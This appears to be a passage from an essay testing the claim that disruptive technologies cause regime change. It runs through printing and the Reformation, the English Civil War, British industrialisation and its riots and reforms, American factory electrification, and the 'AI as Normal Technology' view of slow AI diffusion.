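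Dittmar had already used distance from Mainz to study the growth of cities. Cities that had presses by 1500 had grown no faster than others in the century before. From 1500 to 1600 they grew 60% faster than similar cities without presses, and the estimate based on distance from Mainz is higher. Nearly all the advantage went to ports, where merchants could profit from printed manuals on arithmetic and bookkeeping.

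Zhao doubts that distance can support this conclusion. Neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, so distance from almost any point will correlate with almost anything that varies by region. In one set of simulations, she let distance from a random point fully determine an outcome, then tested whether distance from a different random point predicted it. The irrelevant distance appeared statistically significant 94% of the time. She also took an earlier study that had linked Protestantism in German cities to their distance from Wittenberg, and replaced Wittenberg with each of 25 other places. Twenty-four of them gave significant results, and closeness to Rome predicted Protestantism more strongly than closeness to Wittenberg did. She also argues that presses were so widespread by 1480 that distance from Mainz, where printing began, should no longer have mattered in 1500.

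Most of Zhao's tests concern Wittenberg, but Dittmar had run a similar check on Mainz. When he replaced Mainz with Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg, the effect of printing on growth was no longer significant, which suggests that Mainz is not an arbitrary choice, at least for growth. However, Dittmar's result depends on a link between distance from Mainz and city growth, and Rubin found no such link in his own sample for the sixteenth century. The estimate of about 10 points does not depend on Mainz. Printing probably helped the Reformation, but the effect may have been much smaller than the 52-point figure suggests.

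Owning a press also mattered less than what the printer chose to print. Dittmar and Seabold, in *New media and competition*, classified the content of books printed in European cities up to 1600. Cities whose printers produced more Protestant material were more likely to change their institutions, and competition among printers predicted what they produced. A city's only printer might have a comfortable arrangement with the bishop, but where several printers competed, one of them would sell what the public wanted. Competition could have been stronger in cities that were already restless, so Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers, which opened the local market to newcomers at more or less accidental times, and found that the relationships held. This evidence suggests that the political effects of the press depended on how the local printing market worked.

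### England in the 1640s

Hammond gives England more attention than Germany. In Part I of *AI and Leviathan*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, he grants that the immediate causes of the English Civil War were complex, but holds that "the macro story is one of disruptive technological change". In his account, the war came just as printed output began to grow rapidly. Cheap print made people aware of how differently their neighbours thought. When Parliament's controls on the press all but collapsed in 1643, radical Protestants found it easier to find allies and organise against the Church of England. Parliament was contesting King Charles I's authority at the same time, and within a few years the conflict escalated into mass violence and the king's execution.

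Controls on printing failed in 1641, when Parliament abolished Star Chamber, a royal court that had punished unlicensed printing. By 1642 printers were issuing several times as many titles a year as in 1640. The date matters because fighting began in 1642, so a collapse in 1643 could not have helped to start it. Parliament in fact brought licensing back in June 1643, and John Milton wrote *Areopagitica*, the most famous English attack on censorship, to protest against that order.

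With the dates corrected, the pamphlets could have contributed to the war, but a political crisis had freed the presses. Charles had governed without a Parliament since 1629. He called one in 1640 because he needed money to fight the Scots, who had rebelled after he tried to impose a new prayer book on them. That Parliament abolished Star Chamber in the course of its quarrel with him. In the autumn of 1641 a rebellion broke out in Ireland, and neither side trusted the other to command the army that would put it down. Religion, taxation and control of the army had brought the state to a crisis before the censors lost their power, and the pamphlets then made a compromise harder to reach.

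Book prices also count against Hammond's version. If English books had been about equally cheap since 1530, and the machinery had not changed, then there was no technological shock in England around 1640. The law and the public's appetite for news had changed instead. A more defensible version of Hammond's claim would treat print as a slow cause. A century of cheap books had helped to raise literacy, and the pamphlets of 1641 depended on a large reading public. This version is plausible, but it treats print as a condition of the war and politics as the explanation for its timing.

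Nobody has tested the English case the way Rubin tested the German one. His main comparisons leave England out because religion did not vary from one English city to another. The argument for England therefore rests on the order of events in a single case, and that order is compatible with many causes.

Hammond's examples show how well the press could serve a government. He mentions the King James Bible of 1611 and the *Oxford Gazette*, which he calls the first regularly published English newspaper, as signs of how far printing had come. The Bible was a royal project, and the *Gazette* was the official newspaper of Charles II, the executed king's son. By the time the *Gazette* appeared in 1665, the monarchy, the bishops and press licensing had returned. England's republic had lasted eleven years, but some of the reforms survived it, including the abolition of Star Chamber.

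### The nation-state and the settlement of 1648

Hammond argues more broadly that a stronger kind of state emerged from the disorder. In Part II of the Foundation for American Innovation series, he describes how Europe's fragmented kingdoms and principalities merged into nation-states around the time of the printing revolution. These states built armies, professionalised tax collection and threatened their neighbours, who had to do the same. Decades of war followed until the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, when, by his account, states recognised each other's borders. He adds that printing ultimately made possible the impersonal legal institutions that individual liberty came to depend on.

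In this account, military competition drives state-building, and printing is included mainly because it arrived at about the same time. Dittmar notes that the historian Fernand Braudel counted three great technological revolutions between 1400 and 1800: printing, artillery and navigation. Cannon matter much more than the press in explaining state-building, because they made old castle walls useless and armies more expensive, which gave rulers a direct reason to raise taxes and absorb weaker neighbours.

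Dittmar's count of cities with presses by 1500, arranged by modern country, suggests that the regions with the most presses consolidated late, the opposite of what we would expect if print had consolidated states. Italy had 56 such cities and Germany 40, while England had 3. England was already one kingdom with a central government, but Italy did not become a single state until 1861, nor Germany until 1871. The comparison is rough, because a divided country has many capitals and so many places where a printer can make a living, whereas one press near London could supply much of England. But in that case political structure was shaping the spread of printing, and Hammond's argument requires the reverse.

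The peace fits his description only in part. Cantoni's *Adopting a New Religion* (2012) explains that within the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union of territories that covered most of Germany, the settlement guaranteed each territory's religion as it had stood in 1624. Princes could no longer impose a different religion, as they had done freely since the 1520s, so the treaty made them less sovereign in religion. The Empire also lasted for more than 150 years after the treaty.

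Print is more likely to have contributed to the wars that came before the peace. Dittmar found that German cities with early presses grew more slowly than other German cities between 1500 and 1800, unlike early-press cities in most of Europe. He connects this with the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648, which emptied many prosperous cities. He warns against treating the war as unrelated to the press, because print had helped to spread the Reformation and Catholic and Protestant armies fought the war. The conflicts that printing contributed to may have partly offset any economic gain from it.

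The lags depend on which effect one has in mind:

| Arrival of the press | Effect | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mainz, about 1450 | Luther's theses, 1517 | 67 years |
| Mainz, about 1450 | Prussia officially Protestant, 1525 | 75 years |
| Mainz, about 1450 | English Civil War, 1642 | 192 years |
| Westminster, 1476 | English Civil War, 1642 | 166 years |
| Mainz, about 1450 | Peace of Westphalia, 1648 | 198 years |

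Germany had had printing presses for two generations before 1517, and the Church had bought from printers throughout. An observer in 1510 would have found that printing had had very little political effect. Then a dispute over doctrine gave printers explosive material, and within a decade institutions that had stood for centuries gave way in some cities. But the longer the lag between the arrival of the press and an upheaval, the weaker the case that the press caused it. Almost everything else about European politics also changed in the 192 years between the arrival of the press and the English Civil War.

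### Doubts about the print revolution

Much of the case for print as a historical force goes back to Elizabeth Eisenstein's *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Eisenstein argued that print, besides multiplying books, gave scholars in different places identical copies of a text, which they could compare and correct, and preserved knowledge that scribes would have lost or garbled. She also thought that print changed political loyalty, because readers could silently take up a cause that had no supporters in their own parish.

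Adrian Johns disputed this in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). Early printed books were full of errors, and pirated editions were common. Readers had no reason to trust a text merely because it was printed. In Johns's account, printers, booksellers and authors had to build that trust over generations, through their conduct and trade rules. If he is right, the stability that Eisenstein attributed to the printing press came partly from institutions. Pettegree, more sceptical about the economics, remarks in *Print and the Reformation* that the scholars who welcomed printing knew they wanted more and cheaper books, but had much less idea how the industry could cover its costs.

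Rubin thinks his result survives Johns's criticism. Johns also showed that people went on copying texts by hand for well over a century after Gutenberg, but the link between printing and the Reformation depends only on how fast a press could reproduce a pamphlet. That seems right, since a pamphlet attacking the pope did not need to be accurate to be effective. Johns's argument is a stronger objection to the claim that print led to impersonal law and modern government, because those depend on texts that people can trust.

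Printing also existed for centuries in places where no Reformation followed, so printing alone was not enough to cause one. China had movable characters by around 1000 CE, according to Boston University's *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024), and Korean printers used metal type before Gutenberg was born. The comparison is weaker evidence against Hammond than it looks, because China differed from Europe in two relevant ways. Written Chinese needs thousands of characters, so movable type saved less labour than it did with an alphabet, and most Chinese printers still carved whole pages into wooden blocks. China also had no single church with a monopoly on doctrine for pamphleteers to attack.

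The Ottoman Empire, by contrast, restricted printing in Arabic script. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the 1490s, so the technology was available, but the first press to print Turkish books in Arabic script opened only in the 1720s. The economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin argue that the sultans relied on religious scholars to legitimise their rule, and that cheap books would have weakened those scholars. A government strong enough to refuse a technology could therefore delay its effects for more than two centuries. The absence of an Ottoman Reformation is weak evidence about print's effects, because the same alliance between ruler and clergy could explain both the lack of presses and the lack of a revolt.

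Governments could also fall without new media. The Ming dynasty collapsed in 1644, centuries after printing had become common in China. In 1648 Ottoman soldiers and officials deposed Sultan Ibrahim and had him killed, though the empire had almost no printing in its main languages. Less than six months later, the English executed Charles. But the Ottomans put Ibrahim's young son on the throne, and the Qing, who replaced the Ming, kept much of the Ming administration. Only the English abolished the monarchy, after several years in which people had argued in thousands of pamphlets over who had the right to rule.

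## Industrialisation in Britain

Britain was the first country to industrialise, and it kept its monarchy, Parliament and established Church throughout. That makes it an awkward precedent for Hammond, who lists industrialisation with farming and printing among the technologies that brought regime change. Parliament did reform much of the country's system of government between 1832 and the 1850s, but the new machines were only one of many reasons. Their importance depends on whether one looks at the whole economy or at particular trades. Between the 1760s and the 1830s, the usual dates for the industrial revolution, national output per worker grew slowly. Over the same decades, hundreds of thousands of hand spinners lost their work, and handloom weavers soon lost theirs too.

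### Slow growth in the national figures

In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output per worker grew by 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830. Later research has cut that figure by more than two-thirds. In *British Industrialization Before 1841*, Harley built new indices of industrial production and found that industry had grown about a third more slowly than earlier estimates implied, from a base nearly twice as large. In 1992 he and Nicholas Crafts put the growth of output per worker at 0.38% a year from 1780 to 1830. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), Crafts used newer annual estimates of national output and got 0.31% for 1800 to 1830, after which the rate tripled. Crafts and Mills, in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (2016), find that growth per person sped up before the industrial revolution and again after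 it.

The famous inventions had so little effect on the totals because they touched so few people. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of the workforce. Steam was slower still. James Watt patented his engine in 1769, but by Crafts's figures steam added just 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, some eighty to a hundred years after the patent. The early low-pressure engines burned too much coal to be worth installing in most places, and high-pressure engines became general only after 1850. (Factories that later replaced steam with electric motors also waited decades for the gains.)

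Population growth makes it harder to tell how machines affected wages. The population grew by about 0.36% a year before 1770 and 1.13% a year in the following fifty years. The older economy could have supported growth of a little under 0.5% a year without wages falling, and Crafts calculates that the extra people would have cut real wages in that economy by about a quarter. Real earnings instead rose by 11.6% between 1770 and 1820, a good result by earlier standards, though slow compared with later growth.

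### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels accused England's industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. The economic historian Robert Allen thinks Engels was largely right about the decades before he wrote. In *Engels' pause* (2009), Allen reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. In his model, new technology increased the demand for capital, which raised profits. Owners saved and invested part of these profits, and wages caught up once there was enough capital to go with the technology.

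Crafts disputes the size of the gap, arguing that Allen's method, correctly applied, gives 39% for growth in output per worker. The 12% for real wages comes from an older wage index, and Allen's cost-of-living figures would raise it to 18%. Two other series show real wages rising by 35% and 46.5%, which would close the gap or reverse it. But Allen rejects the higher one, by Gregory Clark, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either. Crafts therefore still accepts that workers' living standards lagged behind output for about two generations.

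They disagree more sharply about how the national income was divided, and the dispute turns on which prices one uses to adjust money wages. A worker's standard of living depends on the price of what workers buy, such as bread. Labour's share of national income depends on the price of everything the country produces, which included cotton cloth that was getting cheaper every year. Crafts calculates both:

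| Measure | 1770–1800 | 1800–1830 | 1830–1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 0.43% | 0.31% | 0.92% |
| Earnings, adjusted for the cost of living | 0.30% | 0.15% | 1.01% |
| Earnings, adjusted for the price of output | 0.14% | 0.59% | 0.99% |

All the figures in the table are growth per year. Allen had only the cost-of-living series, and concluded that labour's share fell from 55.8% in 1800 to 44.4% in 1860. Using the earnings in the last row, Crafts finds that it rose to 60.2%. Profits grew from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, mostly at the expense of rents, which fell from 21.8% to 8.5%. If Crafts is right, the class that lost most was the landowners, who controlled Parliament, and the people who gained most were barely represented there.

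### The end of hand spinning

The ruin of a whole occupation may not show up in an average if its workers are poor enough. Before the factories, women and children all over Britain spun wool, flax and cotton at home, usually for piece rates and often in winter, when there was no farm work. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* puts their number at about 700,000 around 1770, or 8% of the population. Other estimates range from 500,000 full-time workers to more than a million people, including part-timers, but by all of these estimates spinning was the largest manufacturing job in the country.

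Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning frame in 1769. Over the next sixty years output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold, first in cotton and later in wool and flax. By 1851 factory spinning and related work employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Humphries and Schneider (*Stranded spinsters*, 2018) explain why so few women spinners moved to the factories. The first mills stood beside rivers in the Peak District and Lancashire, far from most spinners' homes. Mill owners wanted women and children but had little to offer husbands, and many therefore took orphans from the parishes instead.

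There were no unemployment statistics, so Schneider relied on what observers wrote about particular places. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young found spinning in more than half of the places he described, and work for women almost everywhere. Another survey in 1797 still found only a handful of places short of work. By 1834, when a royal commission questioned parishes about poverty, 34% of the 1,563 that replied had little or irregular work for women, and 14% had none. Schneider also matched parishes in the commission's survey with places Young had visited, and found that more than 40% of these had spinning in 1770 but none reported it in 1834.

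*Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023) dates the first damage to the 1780s, when cotton spinning moved into factories. The 1797 survey suggests that the general collapse of hand spinning came later, between thirty and sixty-five years after Arkwright's patent. Machines ended hand spinning, but women lacked work in 1834 partly because arable farms were also hiring fewer of them.

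The spinners' loss of work was the largest of the period, but it led to very little organised protest. Spinners attacked some machines in the 1770s, and a booklet of 1780 proposed a tax on the machines. Parliament held an inquiry that year into the distress in Lancashire but did nothing. The spinners lived apart from one another, many had other work for part of the year, and their families absorbed much of the loss. Families that could not absorb it applied to the parish for relief.

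### The handloom weavers

The same machines made handloom weavers prosperous for a time, because the cheap yarn had to be woven. Their number rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, and their money wages rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Wages had fallen back to 75 pence by 1830, and only 43,000 weavers were left by 1850.

Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, argues that weavers' high wages brought on the collapse. Edmund Cartwright designed a power loom in 1784 and spent some £30,000 on it without making a profit. William Horrocks patented the first commercial design in 1803. It made only about 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, against 65 for a good hand weaver, but a mill could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day and employ women at lower wages. A second machine, which prepared the thread, let one woman mind two looms. Allen calculates that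 if weavers had earned no more than building labourers, a power loom would have needed about 64 passes a minute to be worth building, and inventors might have given up before reaching that speed. In Ulster, where labour was much cheaper, linen weavers went on working by hand through the 1840s. Manufacturers there brought in power looms after the Irish famine killed or drove out much of the workforce and wages rose.

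Allen makes a similar argument about spinning, but it is weaker. In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Humphries and Schneider examined accounts and piece rates and found that spinners earned little and that their pay did not rise substantially before the machines arrived.

Hand weavers' earnings thus fell back to their old level within 27 years of the first commercial power loom, and four-fifths of their jobs disappeared in the thirty years after 1820. The power loom cannot explain the start of the decline, because few firms had one before 1820. Weavers' fortunes turned after 1815, when their numbers were near their peak and the wars with France had ended. According to Cottontown, a local history site, the merchants who gave out yarn were also undercutting one another. But the power loom kept improving, reaching about 100 passes a minute by 1836, and it prevented any recovery. By the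 middle of the century, building labourers in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as the remaining hand weavers.

### Machine-breakers and the law

The Luddites, who broke machines in the Midlands and the north between 1811 and 1816, were mostly skilled men. In Nottinghamshire they attacked stocking frames, a machine invented more than two centuries earlier, because employers were using it to make shoddy goods at lower rates of pay. In Yorkshire they attacked newer machines that finished woollen cloth. War had closed export markets and bread was expensive, so it is hard to say how much of the anger was about technology. The unrest strained the state but did not bring it down. The government made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, sent in some 12,000 troops and hanged more than a dozen men.

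Machines were a direct cause of the replacement of an older institution, the Tudor laws regulating trades. These laws banned a cloth-finishing machine called the gig mill and required long apprenticeships in many trades. When workers in Yorkshire and the West Country tried to have the laws enforced, clothiers asked Parliament to remove them. Parliament suspended the woollen statutes from 1803, repealed them in 1809 and repealed the apprenticeship rules in 1814. Employers then decided matters that the law had previously settled.

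Weavers kept protesting. Their petitions between 1816 and 1821 failed, and in April 1826 weavers in east Lancashire broke into mills and destroyed power looms. The timing again depended on more than the looms. The Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* explains that the financial crisis of late 1825 had set off a deep depression.

The riots that began in the summer of 1830 were far larger. Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots Workers and Threshing Machines in the 1830s* (2019) quotes a count of 3,000 riots in two years, the most serious popular unrest in England since 1700. Farm labourers burned buildings, sent threats signed by an imaginary Captain Swing and, above all, smashed threshing machines. Beating grain out of the ear by hand had been the main winter job in the countryside, and horse-driven machines did in weeks what had taken months.

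Caprettini and Voth's *Rage against the Machines* (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the Swing riots of the early 1830s, which historians had also blamed on bad weather, the Poor Law and the enclosure of common land. Caprettini and Voth used farm advertisements in newspapers to locate the machines and found that parishes with them saw more riots. Farmers might have bought machines where relations with labourers were already bad, so Caprettini and Voth also used the share of heavy soil in each parish, which affected the adoption of machines but did not depend on labour relations, and the result held. There was less rioting where labourers could find other jobs and more where enclosure had already made them poor.

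Heavy soil might have encouraged unrest in other ways, for instance by tying a village to a single crop, but this is still the best evidence from Britain that a machine caused disorder. The machines explain where people rioted better than when. Threshing machines had existed since the 1780s, and farmers had been buying them since the wars with France. Poor harvests in the late 1820s and news of the July 1830 revolution in Paris better explain the timing.

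### The Reform Act of 1832

The riots broke out when the old system of representation was already hard to defend. Manchester and Birmingham had no members of their own, while landowners chose the members for boroughs that had only a handful of voters. The Reform Act of 1832 abolished 56 of these boroughs, gave seats to the industrial towns and extended the vote to most middle-class householders.

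In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) measured the effect of the Swing riots on the 1831 election. They counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies between the elections of 1830 and 1831, then compared the counts with the seats that reformers won. Voters who had seen violence nearby turned to reform, and many of them feared worse violence. Aidt and Franck also describe widespread worry in the London press that farm labourers and workers in the new industrial towns would rise together.

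A later study by the same economists, *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize* (Aidt and Franck, 2019), seems to contradict the first. It analysed how members of Parliament voted on the bill on 22 March 1831, when it passed by one vote, and found that rural violence made no difference to them. Urban violence had some influence, and peaceful campaigning and the prospect of extra seats for their own counties also mattered. But these members had been elected in 1830, before most of the riots. The government lost a later vote, called an election and won a large majority. Rural violence could therefore have influenced voters in that election, even if it had not influenced the previous members.

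Together with Caprettini and Voth's result, this links a machine to a constitutional change. Threshing machines led to riots, and the riots led frightened voters to elect reformers. Researchers have not tested every step of such a link for any other British reform. These riots are only part of the explanation, though. People had complained about the empty boroughs for decades, and the Tory party had split over Catholic rights in 1829. In *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, Aidt and Franck found only limited support for the idea that economic modernisation itself produced the reform. By the earlier definitions, this was reform under pressure, because Parliament changed who elected it but kept its powers. The reform also excluded almost all factory workers, which fits poorly with the argument that states became inclusive because they needed workers.

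### Factories, paupers and clerks

The Factory Act of 1833 has the most obvious connection with machines because it regulated the mills that used them. Acts of 1802 and 1819 had limited children's hours in cotton mills but left enforcement to local magistrates, who rarely acted. The new act banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day. It also created four inspectors, paid by the government, for several thousand mills. Registration of births did not begin until 1837, so inspectors had no record of a child's age and relied on surgeons who guessed it from the child's appearance. The state created this inspectorate 62 years after Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill in 1771. The transfer of enforcement from magistrates to national inspectors was a small case of one institution replacing another.

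The history of poor relief comes closer to the overload that Hammond describes. Since 1601 the law had obliged every parish to support its own poor from a local tax. A parish could not control how many people applied, and income from spinning had kept many families from needing relief. A complaint that Fordham University lists under 1794 describes a widow who could once have supported her children by spinning but now "must become a parish pauper". When the commissioners asked about women's work forty years later, parishes mentioned the loss of spinning unprompted. Humphries and Schneider report that people widely blamed this loss for the soaring cost of relief.

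The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 grouped about 15,000 parishes into unions under a central commission and aimed to offer able-bodied applicants relief only in a workhouse. Conditions inside had to be worse than the life of the poorest independent labourer, to deter anyone who could manage without relief. Many unions nevertheless went on paying people in their own homes. Parliament faced more claims than taxpayers would fund, so it made claiming more unpleasant. Any institution short of capacity can do this, but it also deters people in real need. Relief remained a public duty, so nationally the Act was a reform, although parishes lost their independence.

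How much of this was due to machines is uncertain. Spending on relief had peaked around 1818, in the slump after the wars. The population was growing fast, and Thomas Malthus's followers blamed relief for encouraging large families. Farmers also used relief to keep labourers alive over the winter at other people's expense. Allen thinks the loss of spinning was the underlying cause and the birth rate a distraction. The parish replies support him on the hardship, but nobody has worked out what share of the cost came from the loss of spinning. The Swing riots also contributed, by alarming the government into appointing the commission in 1832.

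The link between industrialisation and civil service reform is weaker. In 1854 a report by Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan recommended that the government choose its clerks by competitive examination instead of patronage. They mentioned the growing volume of public business, some of which came from factories, railways and crowded towns. But Trevelyan had been trying to reform the Treasury for years, the East India Company's service offered a model, and soon after the report appeared, the bungled supply of the army in the Crimea caused a scandal that helped the reformers. The government set up a commission in 1855 to test candidates, but most departments opened their posts to competition only from 1870. Hammond now wants this kind of reform for the American bureaucracy, and in Britain it took sixteen years from the report.

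### The revolutions of 1848

The revolutions of 1848 started in Sicily in January and spread through France, the German states, the Habsburg lands and much of Italy. Britain and Belgium, the two most industrial countries in Europe, had no revolution, although the revolutions should have started there if industrial technology topples governments.

*Economic Crises and the European Revolutions of 1848*, by Berger and Spoerer, found that across 27 countries the main trigger of the revolutions was immediate economic misery and the fear of it. Many people had said so at the time, though historians have often blamed radical ideas and long-term social problems, including the decline of craft work. Potato blight and bad grain harvests struck much of Europe from 1845 to 1847. Bread prices soared, families had less to spend on anything else, and industry slumped. Food shortages and recession therefore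 explain where the revolutions broke out much better than the spread of machines does.

Hardship alone was not enough to cause revolution. Ireland suffered the worst famine in Europe but had only a brief, badly armed rising in July 1848. A food crisis in 1816 and 1817 had passed without a wave of revolutions. What governments did beforehand also mattered. Aidt, Leon and colleagues find in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution repeatedly led nineteenth-century European rulers to grant democratic reforms in advance. Belgium widened its franchise within weeks of the rising in Paris.

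Britain had made its main concession in 1832, when middle-class men gained the vote. In 1846 Parliament also repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept grain prices high for the benefit of landowners. The Chartists, a mass movement that demanded the vote for all men and had the support of many handloom weavers, called a great meeting in London on 10 April 1848. Tens of thousands of special constables turned out against them, many from the middle classes that had gained the vote in 1832. The meeting ended peacefully, and Parliament rejected the Chartists' petition.

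Most of the continental rulers who gave way in 1848 had recovered their power by the end of 1849. France was an exception, though its new republic lasted less than five years before Louis-Napoleon made himself emperor. The most durable change in the Habsburg lands was the end of the labour that peasants owed to their lords, an agricultural institution rather than an industrial one.

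## Electric motors, AI agents and the time companies need

How fast a technology spreads depends largely on companies, and the best-studied example is the electrification of American factories. Manufacturers began driving machines with electric motors in about 1883, but motors did not supply most of the power for factory machinery until around 1919. The economic historian Paul David made the delay famous with *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He compared the dynamo, or electric generator, with the computer, which by then was common in offices but had done little for measured productivity. Writers who expect AI to change the economy slowly often cite this history. Those who expect agents to spread quickly reply that companies need to rebuild far less to use agents than they did to use motors.

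### One engine, one motor

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes steam-powered factories in which a single engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Belts ran from the shafts to the machines, which therefore had to stand in parallel rows. The whole network turned all day, however few machines were in use. If the engine or a main shaft broke, work stopped in an entire room and sometimes the whole factory.

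The first factories to use electric power replaced the steam engine with a large motor but kept nearly everything else, including the shafts and the position of the machines. In 1895 a visitor to a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found one motor in the basement driving 1,200 looms. Motors ran cleanly and steadily, and a mill could take its power from a river some distance away, but there was little money to save. Fuel or electricity made up between 0.5% and 3% of the cost of a product, and Devine puts the total cost of driving machinery at probably about 5%. Cutting that total by a fifth would have made the product about 1% cheaper.

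In the 1890s some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each driven by its own motor through a short shaft. They could then shut down one department while another worked overtime, and they typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. The largest gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. Owners could now place machines in the order the work passed through them. Cranes could move loads through the space where the belts had been, and a breakdown stopped only one machine. The Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area.

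In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who had installed electric drive. Many reported increasing output by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. These were enthusiasts describing their own factories at engineering meetings, so they may have overstated the gains. National statistics also show a large gain, but only much later. The shares below come from the horsepower figures that Devine collected for US factories in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. The last column is an index of output per hour worked, with 1879 as 100.

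| Year | Electric motors' share of power | Steam engines' share of power | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 78% | 127 |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 322 |
| 1939 | 86% | 8% | 376 (in 1937) |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors' share of factory power rose from a twentieth to more than half, but output per hour grew by only 1.2% a year. Over the next ten years it grew by 5.6% a year. Nobody counted how many factories used unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, but Devine infers from textbooks, engineering debates and the design of machine tools that it became the most common system only in the 1920s. If so, productivity growth sped up when factories reorganised around the motor, about forty years after factories first installed motors.

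### Why the rebuilding waited

David's main explanation, quoted in the newsletter post *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, is that replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable. The owner had already paid for the old building, so a new one laid out for unit drive had to be better by enough to cover its entire cost. Some factories never switched, and Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that still ran on line shafts in 1962.

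Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe argue that manufacturers had learned over decades how to get the most out of a steam-era plant, and that closing it would also mean giving up this knowledge for a technology that was at first only slightly better. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, described their research to a congressional committee. In *Gains, Frictions, and Skill Equalization*, Rinehart (2025) gives the tractor as another case. Farmers in the American wheat belt adopted it in the 1920s, but it became common in the corn belt only twenty years later, after tractor makers had adapted it to more kinds of work.

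Manufacturers who wanted unit drive had to wait for toolmakers to adapt machines designed for belts. As late as 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Electricity had to become cheaper too. In 1909 factories generated their own power for 64% of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they bought the power for 57% of it from utilities, whose large steam turbines could produce it more cheaply. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the real momentum of electrification to after 1914–17, when the utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms.

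David and Wright attribute only part of the surge of the 1920s to motors. The First World War and then the immigration laws of 1921 and 1924 ended mass immigration from Europe, and the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to other prices, rose to between 50 and 70% above its level a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers for longer. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 broad industry groups, which suggests a common cause, but electricity and dearer labour could each explain this. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of individual firms in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, helps to separate the two. It finds that manufacturers who electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those who did not. Average wages rose too, although labour's share of income fell. The study links delays in adoption to electricity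 transmission and finance, which suggests that some owners would have electrified sooner if they could have got the power or the money.

Electrification did displace institutions, but on a small scale. Power generation moved from the factory's own engine room to a utility. State-regulated regional utilities largely escaped the control of town governments. Devine dates these regulated monopolies to 1907, 25 years after Thomas Edison began selling electricity. The states replaced the towns as regulators without any collapse of government, and David and Wright think the change made it easier for the utilities to grow.

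### Adoption across countries

American factories may not have been typical, so we need a wider comparison. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag grew shorter for newer technologies throughout the two centuries, so the trend began before computers.

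The 45-year average measures how long a country waited before it began to use a technology, and many of the 166 countries were poor and far from the place of invention. It does not mean that AI will need 45 years to transform American companies, which began using generative AI within months of its release. For them, the relevant lag is between first use and general use. For factory motors, that lag was about 35 years if we count supplying half of all power as general use. Comin and Hobijn's result gives a reason to expect a shorter wait this time, but a country can begin to use a technology sooner without its companies learning to reorganise any faster.

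### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this kind of history to make the strongest case for slow change. A normal technology, in their sense, can still have large effects, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. By calling AI normal, they mean that people and organisations can remain in control of it and that its effects will depend on institutions, as those of earlier technologies did. They present this view as a description of AI today, a forecast for the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

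Their forecast depends on separating stages that people often treat as one. In Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, invention produces a method, such as large language models. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion has two parts. Early adopters first try the product for simple jobs, and later people and organisations adapt their habits and structures to it. A laboratory can complete the first stage very quickly without speeding up the last. A high score on a test of models is evidence about invention, but Narayanan warns in the slides that it doesn't show whether a product is useful.

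Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stages to take decades because people have to change their workflows, learn the risks and reorganise. They expect safety-critical uses to be especially slow. In one of their examples, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The corresponding gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. By this reasoning, counting users can overstate how much a technology is used, just as counting the factories that owned a motor would have overstated electrification in 1900.

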